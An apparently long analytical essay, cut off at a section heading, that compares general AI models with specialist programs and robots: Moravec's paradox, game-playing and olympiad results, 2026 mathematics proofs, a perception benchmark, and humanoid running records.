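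Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and selection has refined those skills so thoroughly that we use them without effort. He estimated that abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, reasoning seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

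The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes nearly all of this in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has ever tested the paradox by comparing how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines. He also thinks that researchers only notice the tasks that fit. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, so neither task attracts much attention.

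Such a filter can have a large effect. Suppose that 100 tasks fall evenly into four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, hard only for people, and hard only for machines. Across all 100, a task's difficulty for people is unrelated to its difficulty for machines. If we leave out the first two groups as uninteresting, the remaining 50 tasks all fit the paradox.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Early programs reasoned well in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, but failed elsewhere because they lacked common sense. Vision was a standard example of a hard problem until neural networks improved sharply around 2012, using ideas that mostly predate Moravec's book.

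The usual reply is that Moravec's paradox was never meant to cover every task. A reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology, for example, calls it simply an irony about things like chess and dishwashers. That is fair, but a claim this modest is of little use for prediction. Vision is also weaker evidence against the paradox than it looks, because Moravec himself expected machines to catch up in perception once computers became powerful enough, and the breakthrough of 2012 depended on faster chips.

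Erdil (2024) offers a more ambitious defence in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. He argues that for a skill to be hard to copy, it must be old and natural selection must have rewarded every improvement in it. Age alone isn't enough, since basic communication is old and computers are far better at it than people. The genome is much too small to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so he thinks evolution refined how the brain is built and how it learns.

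Erdil also explains why we misjudge these skills. We tend to call a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well, but natural selection has left people with similar abilities in the skills it favored most strongly. As a rough guide, the wider the gap between typical and outstanding people after equal training, the sooner machines will do the task. He expected machines to do mathematics, software engineering and research before plumbing, surgery and car repair.

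Progress in mathematics and programming has since supported Erdil's view over that of Narayanan, who wrote that AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved". Narayanan has a partial defence. He suggested that reasoning improves fastest where a machine can check its answers, and proofs and programs are unusually easy to check.

Factory arms fit neither version of the paradox especially well. Unimate was doing heavy manual work in 1961, when chess programs were still weak, and welding robots outperformed people at a motor skill decades before computers could hold a conversation. But the arms could not handle a part that was in the wrong place. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open settings seems to predict the record of physical work better than the distinction between thinking and moving.

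### Table tennis

Table tennis is a useful test because it demands fast perception and fine motor control but always uses the same kind of table and ball. The engineer John Billingsley proposed robot contests in 1983. Progress was slow, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people of mixed ability but lost every match against the advanced players.

Sony's Ace, a robot arm with eight joints, reached a much higher level after learning to rally by trial and error in simulation. Sony AI (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players but lost to both professionals it played. It returned more than 75 per cent of balls spinning at up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns a second, and reacted well to balls that clipped the net.

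Sony's engineers then enlarged the neural network, fitted stronger motors and retrained the system on shots from real matches. They also improved its models of how the ball bounces off the racket and table. These models combine equations with learned corrections, because the equations alone don't describe the contact well enough. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026.

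| Player | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches that Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | Yes | 100% |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | Yes | 100% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | No | 75%, then 100% |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | No | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | Yes | 33% |
| Okano | 179 (men) | No | 100% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | Yes | 50% |
| Ono | 296 (men) | No | 0% |

Each percentage comes from a handful of matches, and every player was facing Ace for the first time. Sony AI says the matches followed official rules, but several games ended 11–10, and international rules require a two-point lead. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She found it hard to read because it moved early, stopped and then hit the ball. The professionals could still put much more spin on the ball than Ace.

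Ace also had help that no human player has. Nine cameras around the court tracked the ball, and three more camera systems followed its printed logo to measure spin. *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Billingsley, who praises the achievement but says that Sony "used sledgehammer techniques". Sony's researchers reply that they deliberately kept the arm's speed and reach close to an athlete's, because it would have been easy to build a machine that simply hit the ball too fast to return.

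Erdil's rule of thumb copes with this result better than Moravec's original claim does. Table tennis is perception and movement through and through, but professionals are vastly better at it than ordinary people, which by Erdil's measure makes it a likelier early win for machines than loading a dishwasher. (The comparison is loose, because professionals have also trained for far longer.)

Humanoid robots are still well behind Ace. Twelve teams entered the first table-tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, and a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2–0 (Zhang, 2026, *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*). One humanoid also rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening ceremony. The robots had no cameras of their own and depended on ten mounted around the table (Global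 Times, 2026, *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning*).

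## Calculation, games and reasoning: from single-purpose programs to general models, 1945 to 2026

A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out the flight of one artillery shell. ENIAC, an electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished for the US Army in late 1945, took about 30 seconds, about 2,400 times as fast. It was also more adaptable than a locomotive or a factory arm. Operators could set it up for a different calculation by resetting its switches and cables, though this could take days. Its first real job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Later computers kept their programs in memory and could change jobs almost at once.

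A computer is a general machine, but each early program did one job that its author had already worked out how to do. General competence would need a general program, and researchers wrote one surprisingly early.

### The General Problem Solver and expert systems

Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they had developed with the programmer Cliff Shaw. GPS compared the current state of a problem with the goal, chose a difference and searched for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation didn't fit the current state, GPS set a subgoal of changing the state until the operation could be applied. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

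A worked example in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows the method on a logic problem. GPS had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R" with a fixed list of permitted rules:

1. The two halves were in the wrong order, so GPS applied a rule that swaps the sides of an "and". This gave "if not P then Q, and R".
2. The first half still contained "if" where the goal had "or". GPS tried a rule about "or", but the rule needed an "or" to work on. Producing one was no easier than the original problem, so GPS dropped the attempt.
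3. Another rule turned "if not P then Q" into "P or Q".
4. A final swap gave "Q or P", which matched the goal.

According to Taylor & Francis, the General Problem Solver (GPS) was the first program to separate knowledge about a problem from the strategy for solving it. In principle, the same strategy could work on any problem. By 1969, GPS had solved 11 kinds of problem, including symbolic integration and the Tower of Hanoi.

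But for each kind of problem, a person first had to list the objects, the permitted operations and the differences each operation could reduce. This preparation was much of the intelligent work. It served the same purpose as the clamps and feeders that hold and position parts for a factory arm. Few problems outside textbooks come with a complete list of permitted operations.

GPS also struggled as problems got longer. If there are $b$ possible operations at each step and the solution takes $d$ steps, the number of sequences is

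$$N = b^d$$

With 12 rules and 10 steps, there are about 62 billion possible sequences. Choosing rules by how they reduce the difference between the current state and the goal removes most of these sequences, but it fails when a solution has to move away from the goal for a while. For example, someone who has solved one face of a Rubik's cube has to disturb it temporarily to solve the rest. The General Problem Solver (GPS) never solved a real-world problem, though some of its ideas survived in a later general system called Soar.

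Many researchers concluded that a program needed knowledge more than a clever general strategy. In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began DENDRAL, which identified molecules from laboratory measurements. Such programs became known as expert systems. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used about 500 if-then rules from doctors to recommend treatment for serious infections. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists found 65 per cent of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty.

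Expert systems failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades trying to give computers common sense, remarked that a skin-disease program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Expert systems also took a lot of work to maintain. The computer maker DEC used one to choose the parts for customers' orders, and its engineers had to revise a large share of the system's thousands of rules every year as the products changed.

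### Chess, Go and proteins

In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost 40. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½, after losing to him the year before. It examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips, and scored them with a formula its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts or discuss chess, and its chips were of no use for anything but chess.

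Searching that way works badly in Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and where nobody had written a good formula for who is ahead. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, one neural network trained on 30 million positions from human games to suggest likely moves, then improved by playing against copies of itself. Another learned to estimate the chance of winning. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The program could only play Go on the standard board, and a DeepMind engineer had to place its stones.

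Superhuman programs could also have weaknesses within their own task. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, using a tactic that another computer program had found. He slowly surrounded a large group of stones while keeping up fights elsewhere, which a human opponent of moderate strength would have noticed.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicted it from the sequence of amino acids, which no person could do unaided. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scores above about 90 are roughly as good as laboratory results. But it did not show the steps by which a chain folds, it was unreliable on the effects of single mutations, and its predictions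 gave little information about protein regions that have no fixed shape.

### AlphaZero's general method

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which followed AlphaGo in 2017, used no human games. For a position $s$, its neural network produces a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then uses the network to look ahead, and produces better move probabilities $\pi_a$. AlphaZero plays a game against itself with these improved moves and records the result $z$. Training adjusts the network to reduce

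$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

This leaves out a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first part rewards correct forecasts of the winner. The second pulls the network's first guesses towards the moves that search rates highest, so the next search starts from a better guess and looks further ahead.

AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go from their rules alone. After nine hours of training on chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. But DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, and the chess network was useless at Go. The training procedure carried over from game to game, but it needed exact rules, a clear winner and a great deal of practice. The chess network trained on 44 million games, many times more than any grandmaster could play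 in a lifetime, so it did poorly by Chollet's standard of efficient learning.

### Why broad pre-training changed the order

Every specialist described so far began with a task. A language model begins with text about almost everything. During pre-training it learns to predict each word, or piece of a word, $x_t$ from those before it, by reducing

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

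Text contains examples of translation, medicine and chess, although this formula has no term for any of them. To predict the last line of a worked calculation, a model has to get at least some of the arithmetic right. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt many tasks when given a few examples in its instructions, with no further training.

Early general models could do many tasks, but they did some of them poorly. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. This made it worse at addition than ENIAC, a machine built for calculation 75 years earlier.

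Pre-training made specialist systems easier to build, because developers can train an existing general model further on a chosen task instead of collecting all the data for it from scratch. From 2024, developers also used reinforcement learning to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In this method, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Many specialist reasoning systems are now adaptations of general ones.

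### A programming contest

One such adaptation was o1-ioi, which OpenAI built from its general reasoning model o1 to enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the extra training, which emphasised hard programming problems, and an elaborate strategy that engineers designed by hand.

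IOI problems are divided into subtasks that earn separate points. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs, generators for 256 random test inputs, and checkers to discard invalid inputs. The engineers' software grouped the candidates that gave the same outputs on every test, scored each group, and submitted programs from the highest-scoring groups, starting with the hardest subtasks. The engineers had tuned this group scoring on earlier years' problems.

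The system competed under the same rules as the students, with ten hours to solve six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It finished at the 49th percentile. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, with no strategy designed for the contest. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. The gold medal threshold was about 360 points.

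| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

On Codeforces, a programming contest website with ratings like those in chess, the general model o1 had a simulated rating of 1673. Extra training on code raised it by 134 points, and the hand-built selection added another 407. o3 then reached 2724, which was 510 points above the whole specialist system and better than 99.8 per cent of competitors.

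This is partly because o3 had learned some of the strategy in training. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' answers.

The comparison was uneven because OpenAI tested o3 after the event, and o3 had more reinforcement learning and newer data, although its training data ended before the contest. A later general model beat an earlier specialist, but the result does not show how o3 would have done with the hand-built strategy as well. Such strategies still help weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar process of grouping and ranking brought a freely available general model up to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

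### The mathematical olympiad

The specialists did better in mathematics, where their lead lasted about a year. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the equivalent contest for school mathematicians, including the hardest, which only five students solved. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

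AlphaProof combined a pre-trained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a valid proof could take the place of a win in a board game. It trained on millions of problems before the contest and on variations of the contest problems during it. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, and solved its problem in 19 seconds after receiving a formal version.

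People had to translate the problems into formal language first. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved either of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

A year later, general models scored 35 out of 42 on the new International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, enough for gold. They worked from the official wording, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports one such result, which IMO coordinators graded. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model without tools or internet access, and had three former medallists grade each proof. The OpenAI researcher Noam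 Brown said that "this isn't an IMO-specific model" (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

These models were general only to a degree. Google had given its model extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. The problems also differed between the two years, so the scores of 28 and 35 aren't strictly comparable. Still, the general models scored higher without needing translators or three days. Together with o3, they are good evidence that a general system can overtake specialized systems at the task those systems were built for.

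### The mathematics results of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The company's previous best model scored 83.0 per cent.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on general competence, because the test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then win. When the test came out earlier in 2026, people could solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1 per cent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

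OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up carries over only the notes the model writes, while OpenAI's also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's set-up seems fair for comparing the model with people, since they remember what they were just thinking, but the standard one is better for comparing models from different companies.

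ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With OpenAI's set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That is far less play than AlphaZero's 44 million games, and it meets part of Chollet's demand for efficient learning. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games are small, have fixed rules and always respond to an action in the same way.

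By then general models were also producing new mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra question dating from 1939 (Fortune, 2026). In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked for 88 hours, and that a dispute followed over how much credit belonged to the people whose research the agents built on.

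The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was more famous than either. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis places every zero of this function on the line where the real part of $s$ is one half. If so, the prime numbers stay very close to a smooth estimate of how many there should be. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million.

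In the summer of 2026, Anthropic employees told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. This first attempt fell short, but Anthropic reported that the model had raised a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), this took a day and a half, during which Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself working on parts of the problem.

On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. In ordinary mathematical writing it would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

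The proof's length is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a reader can trust the argument without following it. People have to check that the short formal statement at the end is the Riemann hypothesis, and software checks the rest. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists checks on all 175,187 of the proof's modules and found that it assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A 76,000-line version followed within the week.

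In 2024 it was a specialized system, AlphaProof, that worked in Lean, and people had to translate problems into Lean for it. By late 2026 a general model could write enormous amounts of Lean. The proof is weaker evidence of autonomy, since Alpöge, an expert in number theory, worked on it with Claude. A wrong step in mathematics also does little harm, because the only loss is the time it takes to try another.

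### Humanity's First Exam

The same generation of models still makes mistakes on questions that take a person about a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of one original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times without tools.

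On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right four times over, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. If $c_j$ of the six answers to question $j$ are correct, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This standard is severe, since a model that gets one of the 24 answers in a family wrong scores only a third for that family. The five best models averaged 86 per cent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. The highest score went to GPT-6.2 Astra, an update of the September model. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 per cent.

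This does not show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions in the final exam correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to repeat each question or answer the variants. If their errors were independent, a person with 90.8 per cent accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. The errors may well not be independent, since a person who understands a question will probably get it right again. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on models' known weak spots.

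Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Most often a model misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. More reasoning barely helped, since a model that misreads a picture at the start can reason at length and still miscount the objects in it. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of one Google model from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

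Another test gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive questions about pictures and traced 53 per cent to perception. Another 41 per cent came from wrong inferences about things the picture didn't show directly, such as hidden quantities or people's intentions, and only 5 per cent came from abstract reasoning.

Kelly and colleagues also came close to running the test that Narayanan said nobody had run on Moravec's paradox. Across 19 types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest types for people and the hardest for models.

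Narayanan's complaint about selection applies to this result too. The exam included only questions that looked easy for people and made a model's failure seem absurd, which are exactly the tasks that fit the paradox. So −0.64 probably overstates the reversal across tasks in general. The failures are still real, and a robot in an ordinary house would need perception most.

Astra's other results were also uneven. In September it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests professional work. There are no human scores for comparison, but the model was clearly further from a perfect score in office software than in research mathematics.

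### Where specialists still lead

General models have caught up with specialized programs mainly on tasks that people do in words and symbols. Predicting a protein's shape instead means working out the positions of thousands of atoms. AlphaFold was built around that geometry and trained on well over 100,000 known structures, so a general model asked for a protein's shape does best to run AlphaFold and read the output.

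Weather forecasting is similar. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, released in 2023, learned from about four decades of global temperature, wind and pressure records. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. A general model can explain a forecast or write the software that delivers it, but training on text about the weather is a poor substitute for training on the measurements.

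General models have also been slow to overtake specialised programs at board games. In August 2025, when o3 won a chess tournament for general models, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated that it played at about the level of a casual club player. Later models may be much stronger. But Stockfish plays far above Carlsen's level on an ordinary phone, and a general model that needed a data centre to match it would offer a chess player little that Stockfish doesn't, apart from the ability to hold a conversation.

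## Robots on legs, 2015 to 2026

Many of the humanoids at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge fell over, and ten years later most of the robots in a Beijing half-marathon failed to finish. By 2025 general-purpose models were overtaking specialists at mathematics, but two-legged robots still couldn't outrun a good amateur. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record.

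In April 2024, Burden and colleagues compared running robots with animals and found that animals were faster at every size, with a larger lead on rough or soft ground. Animals also jumped higher than robots of similar mass and turned more sharply. The fastest running robot was WildCat, a four-legged machine that reached about 32 kilometres an hour.

Robots looked better on range because Ranger had walked 65 kilometres, but the walk took 31 hours, an average of 2.1 kilometres an hour. An average person carries enough fat to keep walking long after Ranger's battery would be empty. Exceptional athletes can run hundreds of kilometres over several days if they can eat on the way, although digestion limits a person who runs every day for 100 days to about 40 kilometres a day. Animals led most clearly in robustness. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its weight without tiring, and some animals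 run undisturbed over bumps taller than they are.

### The parts of a runner

Burden and colleagues looked for the cause by dividing each runner into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (motors or muscles), sensing and control. These are their main comparisons for runners heavier than a kilogram.

| Subsystem | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Useful energy per kilogram of fuel | Fat stores over twice as much as petrol in an engine and about 50 times as much as batteries |
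| Power | Speed of refuelling | A petrol tank fills about 10 times faster than a battery charges or a gut digests |
| Frame | Strength for its density | Carbon fibre is about 10 times better than bone, insect cuticle or metal |
| Actuation | Peak torque per kilogram | Muscle beats motors without gears by 2 to 5 times, but suitable gears close the gap |
| Actuation | Specific power | Motors beat muscle by 10 times or more at their peak |
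| Sensing | Number of strain and touch sensors | A person has about 250,000 and a robot usually has a handful |
| Control | Delay in carrying a signal | Nerves take at least 1,000 times as long as a network cable |
| Control | Number of neurons and connections | Animals lead by orders of magnitude |

The battery figure overstates fat's advantage in movement because it measures the energy that reaches the muscle. Muscle fibres turn only about 30 per cent of that energy into work, while motors can convert more than 90 per cent of what a battery delivers. Fat's advantage falls from 50 times to about 17 when measured as work at the joints, which is still enough to explain much of the difference in range.

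The role of animals' larger brains in running is harder to judge. Burden and colleagues doubted that running needs so many neurons, because some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400.

### Why good parts made slow runners

Since engineers had parts as good as an animal's in most respects, Burden and colleagues concluded that the main problem was integration, or how the parts work together. To support this, they imagined a "muscle-bound monstrosity" that burned fat, had carbon-fibre bones and used fast cables as nerves. They suspected that even a simulated version, with an unbreakable frame and perfect information about its own movements, would be less agile and robust than real animals.

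They named four obstacles to better integration:

- Engineers lack measures for most of what makes a good runner, so they can't improve a design systematically.
- An improvement to one part can limit another. A bigger motor at the ankle, for example, adds power but makes the leg harder to swing.
- Parts can behave differently in combination, especially when feedback connects them, and engineers often discover this only by building the whole machine.
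- There are too many combinations to try. Twenty design choices with ten options each would give $10^{20}$ possible robots.

They proposed perfecting small groups of parts together as a remedy. One existing example is a joint that combines a motor, a spring, a sensor and a simple controller. The spring softens impacts, and the amount it stretches shows how much force the joint is applying.

The review reached its conclusion by elimination, so the conclusion depends on how the review judged each part. Nobody has tested its imaginary cyborg. The review compared representative examples informally instead of attempting a meta-analysis, because it found no principled way to average such different animals and machines. This may overstate the quality of engineered parts, since no single robot had the best part in every category. Sensors and neurons may also explain more of the gap than the review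 allows. A wasp shows that a tiny brain is enough for flight, but not that one is enough for running across rubble.

Burden and colleagues still expected robots to outrun animals eventually. Animals have had 1,000 to 10 million times as many generations as robots, but engineers can copy a good design straight away, while a better leg that evolves in one species doesn't spread to others.

### The Beijing records

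Twenty-one humanoid robots started the Beijing half-marathon in April 2025, but only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, a time many amateurs could beat.

On 19 April 2026 a robot called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, won the next race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57:20 the month before. Lightning averaged 25 kilometres an hour to Kiplimo's 22, even though it hit a barricade near the end, fell and needed people to help it up. Smithsonian Magazine's *A humanoid robot just beat the human world record* gives 1:07:47 as the time of the fastest person in Beijing that day.

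Robots broke more records in August at the World Humanoid Robot Games, which brought 2,056 robots to an indoor speed-skating oval in Beijing. *第二届世界人形机器人运动会多项纪录被破* (阳, 2026) compares several results with those of the first Games a year earlier. The table also includes the sprint and the half-marathon.

| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Over 20 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
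| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |
| High jump | 0.96 m, standing | 3.40 m, standing | 2.45 m, with a run-up |

Over 1,500 metres the winning robot averaged 10.6 metres per second, slightly faster than Bolt's average over 100 metres. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports that all four finalists in the 400 metres beat the human record and that three of them were Lightning robots entered by different teams, so the results did not depend on one exceptional machine.

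Tiangong Ultra's 100-metre time fell from 9.39 seconds on 22 August to 8.86 on the 25th and 8.64 on the 26th. Much of the improvement came from a better start. *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the robot stood still for almost a second at the start of its first record run, apparently because it had not registered the signal. Bolt had reacted in 0.146 seconds. In *Exclusive-After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* (Baptista, 2026), the lead developer, Jack Guo, estimates that the team cut the robot's response time by about half a second before the semi-final, which would account for nearly all of the improvement from 9.39 to 8.86.

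The high jump gives a rough idea of the power involved. Suppose that the robot's legs pushed evenly through half a metre and that its centre of mass then rose another 2.5 metres. Its take-off speed would have been

$$v = \sqrt{2 g h} = \sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times 2.5} = 7 \text{ m/s}$$

The push would have lasted about a seventh of a second and required about 200 watts per kilogram of the robot's total mass. The cautious estimate for a horse was 100 watts per kilogram of muscle alone. Springs may have supplied some of the robot's power, as tendons do in animals.

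### What made the robots faster

Like the racing drones, the sprinters learned in simulation, where a robot can fall any number of times without damage. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) traces the method to Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University that ran 5 kilometres outdoors in 2021. Alan Fern, who helped train Cassie, saw no scientific advance in how the 2026 robots ran and credited "good old-fashioned engineering and investment".

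Much of that engineering went into the motors. A motor's torque $\tau$ is proportional to the current through it, and the heat it produces is proportional to the square of the current, so

$$P_{\text{heat}} \propto \tau^2$$

Doubling a motor's torque quadruples the heat it produces. A motor can absorb the heat of a ten-second sprint, but over 50 minutes it has to shed heat as fast as it produces it. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that cooling had been the bottleneck for long runs. Honor solved this with a liquid-cooling system adapted from its phones.

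The design of the body mattered too. Ding pointed out that the fastest robots have huge hip and knee motors but light shins and feet, which reduce the energy lost at each footfall. Tiangong Ultra's developers also cut weight from its torso and waist.

Running speed is step length times step rate, and Tiangong Ultra gets its speed from a high step rate. Bolt took 41 steps in his record run, averaging 2.44 metres per step and about 4.3 steps a second. The robot appears to have taken more than 50 steps in its first record run, so they averaged under 2 metres, and it must have taken nearly six a second once it was moving. The sports scientist Parunchaya Jamkrajang told AsiaOne that short steps may help a robot keep its balance. Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid lab at the South Korean university KAIST, pointed out that an electric motor can turn a joint directly, without contracting and lengthening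 as muscles do. Elite sprinters slow over the last 20 metres as their muscles tire, but the robot held its top speed to the line.

Honor also lengthened Lightning's legs, from about 95 centimetres in April to 105 centimetres before the Games, according to Popa (2026) in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*. If runners of different sizes move in similar ways, their speed rises with the square root of leg length. The extra 10 centimetres would then add about 5 per cent to Lightning's speed, a small part of the gain in a year when the winning speed over 400 metres more than doubled.

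These explanations only partly support the integration argument. Motors already had ten times the specific power of muscle in 2024, when robots still ran slower than people, so stronger motors can't be the whole reason. Heavy motors at the hip, light shins and a controller trained on the whole body are all forms of integration. Training can also search far more ways of moving than a person could work out by hand, which helps with the last of the four obstacles. But better cooling improves a single part, and Live Science's *Runners have finally completed a sub 2 hour marathon* gives a sharp rise in the motors' power density as the first lesson of the half-marathon. Burden and colleagues' doubts about their cyborg now look too pessimistic, at least for speed in a straight line.

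### Stopping, rough ground and recovery

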